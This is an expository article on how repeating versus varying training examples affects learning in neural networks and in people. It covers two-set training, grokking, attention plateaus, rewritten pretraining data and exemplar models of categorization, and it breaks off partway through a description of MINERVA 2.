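### Why too few distinct examples also fail

The first three rows of the table show that more repetition is not always better. To see how such failures happen, Charton and Kempe trained ten models on the same 200,000 matrices, this time of size 5 × 5, varying only the random starting parameters. For the first 2 million examples, or about 10 epochs, all ten models had low accuracy and a slowly falling loss on new matrices. After that, the loss on new matrices suddenly dropped further in four models, and their accuracy climbed above 95%. In the other six, that loss began to rise while the training loss kept falling, which is how Charton and Kempe define overfitting. The accuracy of these six models never exceeded about 2%.

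The models that had found the rule did not start to overfit until a budget of about 10 million examples, and even then they lost little accuracy. A model trained on a small set therefore has limited time to find the rule before it begins to fit the examples one by one, and at this size, which models found it in time depended on chance.

### Two-set training

If repeats help a model find the rule and a large set delays overfitting, a training set could include both. Charton and Kempe call this two-set training. A program randomly selects S of the N distinct examples as a repeated pool. It then draws each training example from the pool with probability p and from the rest with probability 1 − p. Over a training budget T, the average repeat counts are

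pool: pT / S

rest: (1 − p)T / (N − S)

The best results for greatest common divisors came with N = 100 million, T = 600 million, S = 50,000 and p = 0.25. The models saw each pair in the pool 3,000 times and each remaining pair about 4.5 times, and they identified 69 divisors on average. Models trained evenly on 100 million pairs with the same training budget identified either 27 or 37, as the paper gives both figures. When all the pairs outside the pool were new, two-set models identified 67 divisors, while single-use models identified 25.

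For multiplication modulo 67, the best setting with unlimited new examples used a pool of 2.5 million examples, each shown about 60 times. In that setting, 15 of 26 models learned the task completely, compared with none of 30 single-use models. This task was much more sensitive to the settings. When the pool was doubled to 5 million at the same p, none of 26 models learned the task completely. With only 25 million distinct examples, training evenly on all of them already showed each one 24 times, and three of the five two-set settings did worse than that. On eigenvalues, 9 of 105 two-set models passed 60% accuracy and none of five single-use models did, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

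Charton and Kempe changed one feature of the method at a time to find out what it depends on:

- **Which examples repeat.** They tried pools of small numbers, pools of large divisors and pools of the easiest cases, and almost none improved on a random pool. The easiest cases, pairs whose divisor is a product of 2s and 5s, made the models considerably worse. The best curated pool, which had extra small numbers and extra large divisors, raised the top score only from 69 to 73. Yet that same mixture is very good training material, since models trained on nothing else identify about 91 divisors.
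- **How long the same examples stay in the pool.** With a pool of 250,000 pairs and p = 0.25, the models would see each pair 600 times. Replacing the pool with other pairs after every 25, 50 or 100 showings hardly changed the score.
- **How the examples are grouped.** A model updates its parameters after each batch of 64 examples, and the batches normally contained both repeated and other examples. When each batch came entirely from the pool or entirely from the rest, the models never identified more than 15 divisors, and none learned multiplication.
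- **The shape of the distribution.** Instead of two fixed rates, the researchers let the repeat count decline smoothly across the training set. This worked almost as well.
- **The optimizer.** The advantage remained under four versions of the optimizer, the procedure that turns errors into parameter updates.

Charton and Kempe infer from the first of these results that the benefit comes from seeing exactly the same example again, whatever its content. This puzzles them because a pair in the most successful pool came up only once in every 200,000 examples on average, and they ask how a transformer can treat an example as familiar after such a gap. The experiments don't establish that it does, however, because a small random pool also differs from the full set in its overall statistics. Those differences could affect training even if the model treats familiar and new examples alike.

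### Grokking

Earlier work had shown that repeated training on a small set of examples can teach a model a general rule. In 2022 Power and colleagues trained small transformers on modular arithmetic, such as adding two numbers and taking the remainder. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) recounts that the models soon got nearly every training example right but did no better than chance on new ones. After many times more training steps, accuracy on new examples also rose to nearly 100%. Power and colleagues called this delayed generalization grokking.

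A network can fit the same training set by storing the answers or by computing them. *A Stochastic–Geometric Theory of Scaling Laws in Grokking* (2026) describes grokking as a slow passage from storing to computing. The usual explanation involves weight decay, a common part of training that shrinks all the parameters slightly at every step. Computing the answers can be done with smaller parameters, so weight decay gradually pushes the network toward computing even after it fits every training example. Weight decay cannot be the whole explanation, since *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) derives cases of grokking without it. In that analysis, the delay also depends on the starting parameters, the strength of the pattern and the number of examples.

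Recent work also casts doubt on the idea that a network must memorize before it can generalize. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, timed the two processes separately for transformers of many sizes. The task was division modulo a prime number, with half of all possible problems in the training set. They measured generalization time as the number of epochs a model took to get 99% of the held-out problems right. They measured memorization time by giving a model of the same size an equally large training set with random answers, which it could only memorize, and counting the epochs until it had fitted 99% of them.

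Small models generalized faster than they memorized, and their accuracy on new problems rose without delay, even when they had more than enough capacity to store the whole training set. Larger models memorized much faster, and a consistent delay appeared at roughly the size where memorization became as fast as generalization. So memorization need not be a step toward learning the rule, and may simply happen sooner in a large network.

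Two-set training differs from grokking. Charton and Kempe saw no long delay between fitting the training set and generalizing. Their training sets had millions of examples, whereas grokking experiments use hundreds or thousands, and grokking depends strongly on the optimizer. Adding distinct examples can also have opposite effects in the two settings. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, Kataria (2026) trained networks on modular arithmetic in 384 configurations and estimated that doubling the data made generalization come about four times sooner, compared with only about 1.2 times sooner for doubling the network's width. Grokking is therefore a reason to keep training on a small set, but not to choose a small set when a larger one is available.

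### Escaping a plateau in attention

Charton and Kempe did not explain why repetition helps. In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) proposed a mechanism based on attention, the part of a transformer that sets how much each input token contributes to the output. In many tasks only one or two tokens matter. The model has to learn both which tokens those are and how to use them, and learning either is of little use without the other.

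They studied this in a task simple enough to analyze. The input is a sequence of T tokens, each a list of d random numbers, and the correct output is a fixed matrix W* multiplied by the last token. The model takes a weighted average of all the tokens, with attention weights that sum to 1, and multiplies it by its own matrix W. To solve the task, it must learn to put all its attention on the last token and make W match W*. At the start of training, it gives each token attention 1/T, and W is zero.

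Let w be how far W has moved toward W*, and Δa the last token's lead over the others in the scores that determine attention. Near the start of training, these change at the rates

dw/dt = (1 + Δa) / (√d · T)

dΔa/dt = w / (√d · T)

At first w is zero, so attending to the last token is no better than attending to any other, and Δa does not grow. W improves, but slowly, because the last token makes up only 1/T of the average it learns from. Once w has grown a little, attention begins to shift to the last token. This strengthens the signal for W, and a better W strengthens the signal for attention. The loss therefore stays nearly flat for a long time and then falls abruptly. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the length of the plateau is proportional to √d · T, so it doubles if the sequence is twice as long or if the tokens have four times as many dimensions.

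Now suppose that, with probability p, the last token is always the same list of numbers. W has d directions to learn, and this repetition gives it far more practice in one of them. The model soon knows what to do with the repeated token, which is enough to make attention to the last position worthwhile. Attention shifts there early, and the remaining directions then learn from a much clearer signal. The plateau length becomes

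plateau length ∝ √d · T / √(p²d + (1 − p)²)

Without repetition (p = 0), the divisor is 1 and the plateau has its original length. If the last token is always the same (p = 1), the divisor is √d and the plateau's length no longer depends on the dimension. For d = 64 and p = 0.5, p²d is 16 and (1 − p)² is 0.25, so the divisor is √16.25, or about 4.03, and the plateau is about a quarter as long as it is without repetition. Very rare repeats do not help, because the divisor exceeds 1 only if p is greater than 2/(d + 1), which is about 3% for d = 64.

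Simulations of this simplified model matched the formula closely, including when Zucchet and colleagues measured the loss on sequences without the repeated token. They then trained ordinary two-layer transformers on a harder version of the task, in which the relevant token was marked and could appear anywhere. Repetition again shortened the plateau, especially when d was large, but the formula no longer matched the measurements.

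In another test, each sequence listed pairs of tokens and ended with the first token of one pair, and the model had to supply the second. Asking about two particular tokens more often than the rest roughly halved the time before models began to succeed on sequences without such repetition. Repeating the relevant pair within a single sequence made learning about four times faster, because more of the input was then relevant to the answer.

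Zucchet and colleagues point out that the benefit of repeating a token across sequences is temporary. After the plateau, the model still has to learn all the other directions, and repetition gives it less training in them. With enough training, varied data gives a lower loss. The simplified model reaches the right solution either way, but more realistic transformers can overfit. In the test with pairs, too much repetition led them to learn strategies that failed on ordinary sequences. In some of these runs, accuracy on ordinary sequences began to rise only late in training, much as in grokking.

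*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence that attention can hold up learning in this way. The researchers used Pythia, a family of language models with saved copies from many points in training, and compared the last copy that failed at a task with the first that succeeded. When they imposed the later copy's attention patterns on just 16 of the earlier copy's attention units, the earlier copy recovered most of the missing performance. The experiment did not test whether repetition removes this bottleneck.

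The formula also doesn't closely match Charton and Kempe's experiments, although Zucchet and colleagues cite them as motivation. It describes one token that takes up a large share of the training data. A pool of 50,000 random number pairs has no such dominant example and covers the possible inputs fairly evenly, so it should favor any single direction much less strongly.

### Chance patterns in small samples

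In *Less Data, Faster Training*, Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation that applies more directly to random pools. They argue that the important feature of a small set is the chance imbalances that come with its size. One of their tasks was parity, in which the input is 20 numbers, each +1 or −1, and the correct answer is the product of six of them. The network has to find out which six.

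The researchers trained one group of networks on all 2²⁰ possible inputs, just over a million, and another on a random 16,384 of them. Each update used a group's entire training set, so after the same number of updates, both groups had seen each of their examples equally often. The small-set networks still learned faster, converging in 1,500 updates when the others needed more than 2,000, and a higher repeat count per update cannot explain this. Each small-set update also processed only 1/64 as many examples, which reduced total computation about a hundredfold.

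Repeating examples can help a two-layer network learn because of how its layers depend on each other. The first layer has to find the relevant inputs, but the size of its updates is proportional to the second layer's weights, which start close to zero. Over the full set of inputs, the examples' contributions to the second layer's growth nearly cancel out. In a random sample of N examples, they leave a remainder proportional to 1/√N, which is larger for smaller samples. Training repeatedly on the same sample keeps pushing the second layer's weights in the same direction, and as they grow, the first layer learns faster.

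If this is right, the small set does not have to contain any information about the rule. Liu and colleagues tested this by training networks on a small set with random labels, then on the full set with correct ones. These networks learned parity about as fast as those whose small set had correct labels. Training first on random labels also sped up a transformer's learning of modular addition, which is close to Charton and Kempe's multiplication task.

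Adjusting the layers directly should also give the same benefit without repetition. In simple networks trained on parity, the right starting scale for each layer completely closed the gap between small and large sets. In transformers, larger starting values for the parameters that control attention narrowed the gap, and in some tasks so did a higher learning rate for those parameters. The networks trained on small sets needed much less of this tuning. These results weaken the claim that some rules require repeated examples. Charton and Kempe's tests of different optimizers did not vary these settings, so their models that saw each example only once might have learned multiplication with better settings.

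In both explanations, two parts of a network depend on each other to learn, both start out weak, and repetition strengthens one of them early. Liu and colleagues' explanation also accounts for two of Charton and Kempe's puzzling results: the repeated examples don't need to be chosen carefully, and they don't need to stay the same throughout training. Any random pool has chance imbalances. Their explanation is harder to reconcile with the failure of unmixed batches, because Liu and colleagues' networks often trained on a small set first and a larger one afterward, without mixing the two, and still learned faster.

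Chance patterns may help in a second way, by giving a model something easy to learn first. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (So, Lee and No, 2026) describes small transformers trained to predict rows of cells that are either 0 or 1. A cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbors is 1. Across all possible rows, knowing one neighbor doesn't help predict the cell, but in a small random sample it usually helps slightly by chance. These chance correlations weaken as the sample grows, and beyond a certain size the models took longer to learn from larger training sets.

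Two interventions suggest that these partial clues matter. In a set of 2,000 rows, removing the accidental link between single neighbors and the first predicted row made the models slower to fit their training data. In larger sets, choosing starting rows with 13 to 15 ones out of 20 created partial clues, and models then learned faster, even when tested on ordinary random rows. Chance clues cannot fully explain the advantage of small sets, because it remained after Liu and colleagues removed comparable imbalances from their parity sets.

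So and colleagues also found that the effect depends on the task. When transformers learned to fill in the table of scores used to align two short strings of DNA letters, they needed the fewest updates with an intermediate number of distinct examples. With three-digit multiplication, more distinct examples made learning faster up to a point and then made no difference. The researchers cannot yet predict which pattern a task will follow.

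Liu and colleagues found larger gains from small sets in deeper networks and on harder tasks, and smaller gains in wider networks. They do not expect a gain in computation for plain linear regression, or a visible one for most web text, which already contains many near-duplicates and has no single clear rule to find. Charton and Kempe had suggested that those duplicates might already be helping language models in the same way, but *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports increasingly severe overfitting when language models see their training text more than eight times. Liu and colleagues consider structured tasks such as formal reasoning more promising, and *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports gains from repeating worked solutions when fine-tuning a model that has already learned from ordinary text.

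## The case for varying how the same content is presented

In the mathematical tasks that models learned from exact copies, one rule covered every example. But no rule can derive a person's birthplace from their name, so a learner has to encounter each fact of this kind, usually more than once. The argument for varying the presentation is that a learner who always sees a fact in the same context cannot separate the fact from the incidental details around it. If those details change while the fact stays the same, the learner can ignore them.

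### Varied practice in people

Psychologists have rediscovered this idea many times. In *How variability shapes learning and generalization*, Raviv, Lupyan and Green (2022) reviewed versions of it from different fields and concluded that varied practice tends to make learning harder at first but eventually improves performance on new cases. *The role of variability* (2022), a summary of the review from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, gives the example that infants who have met only Chihuahuas will struggle to learn the category "dog".

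The review covers more than 150 studies, which vary different things. Some change the number of different examples, such as the number of places on a court from which a tennis player practices serving. Others change the practice schedule. Raviv and colleagues distinguish at least four kinds of variation and note that nobody had compared them directly, so it is unclear which helps most.

It is also unclear why variation helps. It may show the learner which features matter. It may cover more of the world, including odd cases, so that a new case is more likely to resemble something familiar. Or it may force the learner to reconstruct a memory each time. Better transfer after varied practice therefore doesn't prove that the learner has extracted a rule.

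*The Transfer of Object Learning after Training with Multiple Exemplars* (Baeck, Maes and colleagues, 2016) tested the effect of varying photographs while keeping the amount of practice constant. Forty-four people practiced recognizing everyday objects, such as umbrellas, in faint, briefly flashed photographs. The program shortened the flash by 10 milliseconds after two correct answers in a row and lengthened it after a mistake, to find the shortest flash at which each person could recognize the objects. In each round, participants saw 20 objects in a single photograph shown four times and another 20 in four different photographs shown once each.

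During three days of practice, people did better on objects shown in a single photograph than on objects shown in four. On the fourth day, they recognized the single photographs at shorter flashes than new photographs of the same objects. For the objects shown in four photographs, they did not measurably differ between familiar and new photographs.

This is limited evidence for variation, because the gap between familiar and new photographs could have closed because people learned each familiar photograph less well. Overall scores on the last day were still better for objects practiced with a single photograph, though not significantly. People also did no better on new photographs of practiced objects than on objects they had never practiced. Improvements from training averaged about 8 milliseconds, less than the program adjusted in a single step.

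In *Memory for incidentally learned categories evolves in the post-learning interval*, Gabay, Karni and colleagues (2023) changed only how the examples were grouped. Participants pressed a key to show where a target had appeared on a screen. Before each target, they heard five short artificial sounds from one of four categories. The category predicted the target's location, but participants weren't told this. One group of 24 heard the same sound five times before each target, while another group of 22 heard five different sounds from the same category. Over the whole session, both groups heard every sound equally often.

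To test whether people had learned the categories, the researchers broke the link between sounds and locations and measured how much responses slowed. On the first day, the group that heard five different sounds slowed by 37 milliseconds and the other group by 4, which was not statistically significant. The next day, the figures were 30 and 22, both significant. On the tenth day, the groups were about equally good at assigning new sounds to the right categories. Variation within each trial helped early but gave no lasting advantage, the reverse of the pattern in the review. This is probably because both groups heard the same variety of sounds over the whole session.

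In the introduction to a dissertation, Gorman surveys experiments on varied practice and describes results for and against it. One of the most favorable comes from a 2008 anagram study by Goode and colleagues. During training, some participants solved LDOOF, an anagram of FLOOD, three times, while others solved DOLOF, FOLOD and OOFLD, which are anagrams of the same word. The varied group did better when everyone was tested on LDOOF, even though only the other group had practiced that arrangement. However, the advantage may be limited to puzzles, because people can get stuck on one arrangement of letters.

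A classic experiment supporting variation did not hold the amount of practice constant. In 1968, Posner and Keele found that people who trained on strongly distorted dot patterns were better at classifying new distorted patterns than people who trained on mild distortions. But participants trained until they reached a set level of accuracy, so those with the harder patterns tended to practice more. When Hu and Nosofsky gave both groups the same number of trials in a 2024 study, the group with mild distortions generalized better. The first study used recognizable shapes as prototypes and the second used random patterns, so the amount of practice may not fully explain the different results.

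The benefit can also depend on what the learner already knows. Braithwaite and Goldstone taught people a concept from probability using either similar or varied example problems. People with some prior knowledge learned more from varied problems, while people with almost none learned more from similar ones. A short introductory lesson was enough to make varied problems more effective. This fits the original argument, since learners must be able to see the common structure to separate it from its setting.

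### One biography or five

The best-known evidence from language models is Allen-Zhu and Li's 2023 experiment with invented biographies. Their models had memorized every biography but could answer questions about people outside the question-training set only if each person's biography appeared in several versions. Each biography gave a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work in six sentences. The researchers chose each sentence from about 50 templates, which let them vary the wording and the sentence order separately.

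| Biographies of each person | Accuracy on questions about other people |
|---|---|
| One, with the facts in a standard order | 9.7% |
| One, with the sentences shuffled | 4.4% |
| Five shuffled versions with the same wording | 70% |
| Five wordings, with the facts in the standard order | 41% |
| Five wordings, each shuffled | 96.6% |

Reordering the biographies helped more than rewording them. Shuffling helped only when each person's biography appeared in several different orders, since a biography shuffled once is still a fixed text. A larger model and more training did not solve the problem, as a model with 682 million parameters still failed after 1,350 passes over data with one biography per person.

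These models were small and trained from scratch only on biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li report similar results with a billion parameters and 20 million people, but a model already trained on much of the web has an advantage. In an experiment by O'Neill and colleagues, Qwen3-4B could often state a fact it had been trained on in one fixed form, even when it failed to apply it.

### Where the model stores a fact

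To find out why the single biographies failed, Allen-Zhu and Li examined the models' internal states. As a language model reads, it converts the text so far into a list of numbers, from which it predicts the next token. They froze a trained model, apart from a small adjustment to its input layer, and trained a simple classifier to predict a fact, such as the person's employer, from that list. They did this just before each of the six facts in each biography.

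In models trained on one biography per person, the classifier named the right employer about 2% of the time, close to guessing, until the word just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The model had learned something closer to "whoever was born on this date in this city and studied this subject at this university works at Meta", and had not connected the employer with the person's name. In models trained on five reworded and shuffled versions of each biography, the classifier was almost always right at the first of the six points, before any of the facts had appeared.

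If a person's employer always comes fifth in a biography, the four facts before it identify the person as well as the name does, so a model can lower its loss by using any of them. If the order changes, the employer sometimes comes first, and then only the name can predict it. Models trained on one biography per person answered 33% of questions about birth dates correctly but did poorly on the rest. The birth date was the only fact that always came directly after the name.

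The researchers also tested this explanation by shuffling the facts in pairs, so that, for example, the university always came before the major. The classifier was then much better at predicting the major if the university had already appeared.

In a second probe, the model was given only a person's name, and a classifier tried to predict the six facts from the model's resulting state. The classifier's accuracy closely matched the model's accuracy at answering questions after fine-tuning. This match held across many versions of the training set, so the probe probably wasn't detecting information that the model never uses, which can happen with probes.

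Only some facts need several versions. Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people with five varied biographies each, whom they call celebrities, and trained the model to answer questions about them. Accuracy on questions about the original people, who still had one biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. The probes showed that the original people's facts were more directly connected to their names, too. Adding ordinary text from Wikipedia and books instead did not help, so the model had to see variation in the same kind of material.

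Questions can have the same effect as paraphrases. When the training set included questions about half the people from the start, the model correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, each of whom had a single fixed biography. So something in the training data has to make the model connect facts with names, but varied biographies are only one way to do this.

### Repeated text against rewritten text

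Developers now use language models to rewrite training text on a large scale. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) report in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* that the builders of the Nemotron-CC dataset rewrote two trillion tokens this way.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues' experiments with invented events are closer to this practice than template biographies are. They had a language model write up each event in five styles, including news articles, blog posts and encyclopedia entries. Models trained without the news articles, or without the blog posts, improved on questions about as much as models trained on all five styles. The poor results from the bare fact sheets may therefore be due to their faster repetition.

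*Kimi K2* (2025), the Kimi Team's report on a trillion-parameter open language model, describes a more direct comparison. The team exposed an early version of the model to the same Wikipedia material ten times in each of three ways, then tested it on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Accuracy was 23.8% after ten passes over the original text, 27.4% after ten passes over a single rewrite, and 28.9% after one pass over ten different rewrites.

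Variety accounts for the smaller part of this gain. About 70% of it came from replacing the original with a single rewrite, even though the model was still trained on the same words ten times. The rewrite may have been easier to learn from. Or the model's earlier training data may have included the original articles, so that even one rewrite added a second version.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, compared rewriting with the best result they could get from repetition. They trained a model with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens of web text, tuning the number of epochs and other settings, and reached a held-out loss of 3.55. They then had a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, rewrite each document in the style of Wikipedia and mixed the rewrites with the originals. The loss fell steadily as they added rewrites and leveled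 off at 3.41 with 32 per document. By their estimate, training without rewrites would have needed 1.48 times as much web text to do as well. They measured the loss on ordinary web pages, so the model was not simply getting better at predicting the rewriter's style.

Joining all the versions of a document into one long text, with the original at the end, produced a larger gain, equivalent to 1.64 times as much text. Much of the additional gain came from longer training, because the model could go through the original documents 32 times before overfitting, compared with 16 times when the rewrites were scattered. In this experiment, varied versions therefore increased the amount of exact repetition that was useful rather than replacing it.

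Niklaus and colleagues compared kinds of rewriting by training models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, half from original web pages and half from rewrites of pages in the same collection. They averaged each model's scores on 12 tests. Training on the original pages alone gave an average of 11.8. Mixing in paraphrases in the style of Wikipedia raised it to 13.1, still below the 13.8 from a better web collection without rewriting. Larger changes of form raised the average further, to 14.3 for tutorials, 14.5 for lists of questions and answers, 14.8 for tables and 15.3 for mathematical word problems.

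Rewrites can become repetitive too. Niklaus and colleagues found that 7,619 of 10,000 word problems written by one small model, Qwen 3, opened with the same word. Those by another, SmolLM2, had 1,897 different openings. Models trained on SmolLM2's rewrites did better, even though about a third of a sample of its word problems lacked a complete solution. The researchers attribute the better results to the greater variety, but SmolLM2 had also been specially trained in rewriting, which may have improved its text in other ways.

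### What else rewriting changes

Experiments with rewritten text rarely change only the presentation. The model that rewrites the text has usually trained on far more text than the model that learns from the rewrites, and it may add knowledge that the original document did not contain. The learning model would then improve because of the added knowledge rather than the varied presentation.

Several findings suggest that rewrites do not help mainly by passing on the rewriter's knowledge. Niklaus and colleagues found that a rewriter with 27 billion parameters produced no better training text than one with 1 billion (14.8 against 15.3), although it presumably knew much more. Kim and colleagues found that a student five times as large gained more from the same rewrites, although a stronger student would be expected to have less to learn from the rewriter. They also cite earlier work in which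 Llama 3.1 8B improved on a test of facts by training on its own rewrites. A decisive experiment would use a rewriter trained only on the student's text, but Kim and colleagues lacked the data and computation to make such a rewriter competent.

Rewriting can also introduce errors. To make a more realistic version of their dataset, Allen-Zhu and Li gave an early Llama model six facts about each fictional person and asked for a short biography. The model made up a husband, three children and a series of promotions for one woman. Such additions do no harm when the test covers only the six original facts, but in ordinary training data they would be false statements. *Kimi K2* describes checking each rewritten passage against its source and rewriting each collection at most twice, but still lists factual accuracy as an unsolved problem for wider use.

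A rewriter may improve a text by leaving things out. *From Data to Device* (2026), a report on a small German language model, describes turning 84 billion tokens of poorly rated web text into 73 billion tokens of textbook and blog prose. A model trained only on the rewrites did about as well as models trained on text that was better to begin with. The rewriting probably shortened the text by dropping repetitive and chatty passages, so the gain may have come from cleaning. Each document was rewritten in only one style, so variety is unlikely to explain much of the gain.

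A new format can also raise scores because it resembles the test. In the study by Niklaus and colleagues, each table came with a question and answer. Training on these tables raised the score on one reading-comprehension test by almost 19 points but lowered scores on tests of common sense. Part of that gain comes from practice at answering questions. Original text was still necessary, because models trained only on tutorials scored 12.3, compared with 14.3 when half the text was original.

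### Better transfer without an abstract rule

Even when variation clearly causes the improvement, the learner may not have separated essential features from incidental ones. In *An instance-based model account of the benefits of varied practice*, Gorman and Goldstone (2022) had people practice launching a projectile under either constant or varied conditions. As in earlier studies, the varied group did better on the transfer test. The traditional explanation is that varied practice teaches a general schema, roughly a formula for adjusting a throw to the distance.

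Gorman and Goldstone tried to explain the result without a schema. Their model stores individual practice attempts and handles a new situation according to its similarity to them. In a common form of such models, similarity shrinks with distance:

similarity = e^(−c × distance)

The constant c sets how steeply similarity falls with distance. For example, at a distance of 3, similarity is 0.05 if c is 1 and 0.22 if c is 0.5. With the same c for both groups, the model could not account for the advantage of varied practice. It could account for the advantage under the assumption that varied practice lowers c, so that each stored attempt influences a wider range of situations.

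A shallower curve also makes new items harder to tell from old ones. Gorman describes an experiment by Hahn and colleagues in which people trained on a more diverse category accepted more distant items as members, but were worse at recognizing which items they had seen before. The same change in the curve's steepness accounted for both results.

The model does not explain why varied practice should flatten the curve, but it does show that a learner can transfer better while storing only examples. The biography results also suggest that transfer can improve without learning a rule. A language model that links an employer to a person's name instead of their birth date has learned no rule about employers, and Allen-Zhu and Li describe rewriting as a way to make memorized knowledge more accessible.

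Similarity would be a less plausible explanation if a varied group did better on the exact task the other group had practiced. In a 1978 study by Kerr and Booth, blindfolded children threw beanbags at a target, some always from 3 feet and others from 2 and 4 feet. Twelve weeks later, those who had practiced from 2 and 4 feet were more accurate from 3 feet than those who had practiced only there. A later study with adults and far more practice found no such advantage at the distance the constant group had practiced, although the varied group did better at distances new to both groups.

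## The case that generalization is built from stored examples

Gorman and Goldstone's account of throwing practice is one of several theories in which people generalize by comparing new cases with examples they remember. If these theories are right, a learner can store examples and still generalize, because learners use the stored examples where other theories say they use a rule. The effect of repeating an example would then depend on what another copy adds to memory.

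### The dispute over dot patterns

The dispute began with experiments that Posner and Keele published in 1968 and 1970, in which people learned to sort distorted dot patterns without seeing the prototypes they were made from. *Context Theory of Classification Learning* (Medin and Schaffer, 1978) reports that, in these and similar experiments, people classified the prototypes about as quickly and accurately as the patterns they had practiced, and better than other new patterns. Over several days, they lost more accuracy on the practiced patterns than on the prototypes.

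The obvious explanation is that people average the patterns in a category as they learn, and remember the average longer than the individual patterns. If so, an exact copy of a pattern only pulls the average toward that pattern.

Medin and Schaffer proposed instead that people classify new cases using only stored examples. In their account, people can accurately classify a prototype they have never seen because it resembles many stored members of its own category and few members of any other. Forgetting also reduces accuracy less for the prototype than for practiced patterns, because the prototype never had a stored record of its own, while a practiced pattern loses the benefit of exactly matching its record as memories blur.

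Since both theories explain the success of prototypes, Medin and Schaffer looked for cases where they disagree. Suppose that each item has four features, such as color and size, and each feature has two values, 1 and 0:

- Category A: 1111, 1110, 0001
- Category B: 0000, 0011, 1100

The prototypes are 1111 and 0000, the most common values in each category. A theory that adds up matches with the prototype predicts that the two are equally easy. Medin and Schaffer's theory multiplies instead. Identical items have a similarity of 1, and each mismatching feature multiplies that similarity by a number between 0 and 1, here 0.3. The nearest neighbor of 1111 is 1110, in the same category, but the nearest neighbor of 0000 is 0001, in the other category. Dividing an item's similarity to its own category by its similarity to all six items gives 0.88 for 1111 and 0.78 for 0000. In four experiments with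 geometric shapes and schematic faces, the multiplying theory consistently accounted for people's choices better than the adding one.

### What an extra copy adds

Nosofsky extended the theory in 1986 to items that differ by degrees, such as dot patterns. Each item is a point in a space, and similarity again falls with the distance d, at a rate set by c:

s = e^(−c × d)

If d is the sum of the differences on each feature, this formula gives Medin and Schaffer's multiplication rule, because adding exponents multiplies the results. The probability of assigning an item to category A is

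P(A) = summed similarity to stored members of A / summed similarity to all stored items

Suppose a learner has stored five items in each of three categories. Homa and colleagues used distances of 0.72 between patterns in the same category and 1.60 between patterns in different categories, taken from earlier research on similar patterns. With c = 2, the similarities are e^(−1.44) = 0.237 within a category and e^(−3.2) = 0.041 between categories.

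| Item | Similarity to its own category | Similarity to the other two | Probability of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the stored items | 1 + 4 × 0.237 = 1.948 | 10 × 0.041 = 0.408 | 0.83 |
| A new item | 5 × 0.237 = 1.185 | 0.408 | 0.74 |

The first row applies to a learner who practices the same 15 items in every round, and the second to one who gets 15 new items each time. The model therefore predicts faster learning with repeated items. Hu and Nosofsky found this, but Homa and colleagues did not. But on a test with new items, both learners have a probability of 0.74. Repetition helps only with the repeated items, because its advantage comes entirely from the match between an item and its own stored copy.

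The number of rounds makes no difference here, because it multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction equally. It does matter if the learner's judgment is noisy. Adding a constant of 1 to the evidence both for and against the correct category lowers the probability for a new item to 0.61 after one round, but it rises to 0.72 after ten. Ten rounds of copies give the same improvement as ten rounds of fresh items if the distances stay the same. In practice, a new item is more likely to lie far from all five repeated items in its category than from all 50 different ones.

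Uneven repetition is more harmful. In Nosofsky's 1988 paper, *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality*, each stored item counts in proportion to how often the learner saw it. Suppose one item in category A appears ten times and the other 14 items once each. With no noise, the probability of classifying a new member of A correctly rises from 0.74 to 0.89, but for new members of the other two categories it falls to 0.60. The copies make the learner more likely to answer "A" but no better at telling the categories apart. Average accuracy across the three categories drops to 0.70.

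### One memory, two kinds of judgment

Exemplar theories seem to imply that people who classify well should also recognize what they studied. Classification and recognition gave different results in a 1977 experiment by Hayes-Roth and Hayes-Roth. People learned to assign fictional individuals to two clubs by age, education and marital status, and saw some much more often than others. They were most confident about the club membership of the prototypes, which they had never seen, but most confident of having seen the individuals shown often. Other psychologists took this as evidence that people had stored both the examples and something more abstract.

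Nosofsky reproduced the pattern with a model that stores only exemplars but uses them differently for classification and recognition. Classification depends on how an item's similarity is divided between the categories, while recognition depends on its total similarity to everything stored. In the fitted model, a frequent individual had a total similarity of 14.9 and a prototype only 5.5, so the frequent individual seemed more familiar. But it also shared features with members of the other club, so its probability of correct classification was 0.78, against 0.865 for the prototype. With one adjustable number, the model ranked the items almost as people did on both tests, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.94.

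The same reasoning applies when a category has more distinct members. Omohundro (1981) taught people categories of 4, 8 and 12 dot patterns and tested them a week later. As category size rose, correct classification of old patterns rose from 85% to 90%, while success at picking the old pattern out of three fell from 58% to 43%. Nosofsky's model produced both trends, because each additional pattern adds to the evidence for the category while making any one pattern less distinctive. The model did worse at matching results from a test given immediately after training. People then recognized about 70% of the patterns from the smallest category, and the basic model could approach this figure only by predicting almost perfect classification, which people did not achieve. Nosofsky suggests that people may also search their memory for particular patterns when the category is small.

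More recently, Nosofsky and Meagher taught people to classify photographs of rocks. An exemplar model gave a better account of which rocks people later recognized than a prototype model or one that stores clusters.

### A prototype assembled at retrieval

Hintzman (1986), in *"Schema Abstraction" in a Multiple-Trace Memory Model*, showed how a memory that contains only individual experiences can still return an abstraction. In this simulation, called MINERVA 2, every experience leaves its own trace, even if it is an exact repeat. A trace is a list of features with values of +1, −1 or 0, where 0 means that the feature is missing. Retrieval has three steps:

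1. The model compares a cue with every trace. Similarity is 1 if all the features match, 0 if matches and mismatches balance, and negative if mismatches predominate.
2. It cubes each similarity to get the trace's activation. A similarity of 0.8 becomes 0.512 and a similarity of 0.2 becomes 0.008, so close matches dominate.
3. It multiplies each trace's features by that trace's activation and adds up the results. Hintzman calls the sum the echo.

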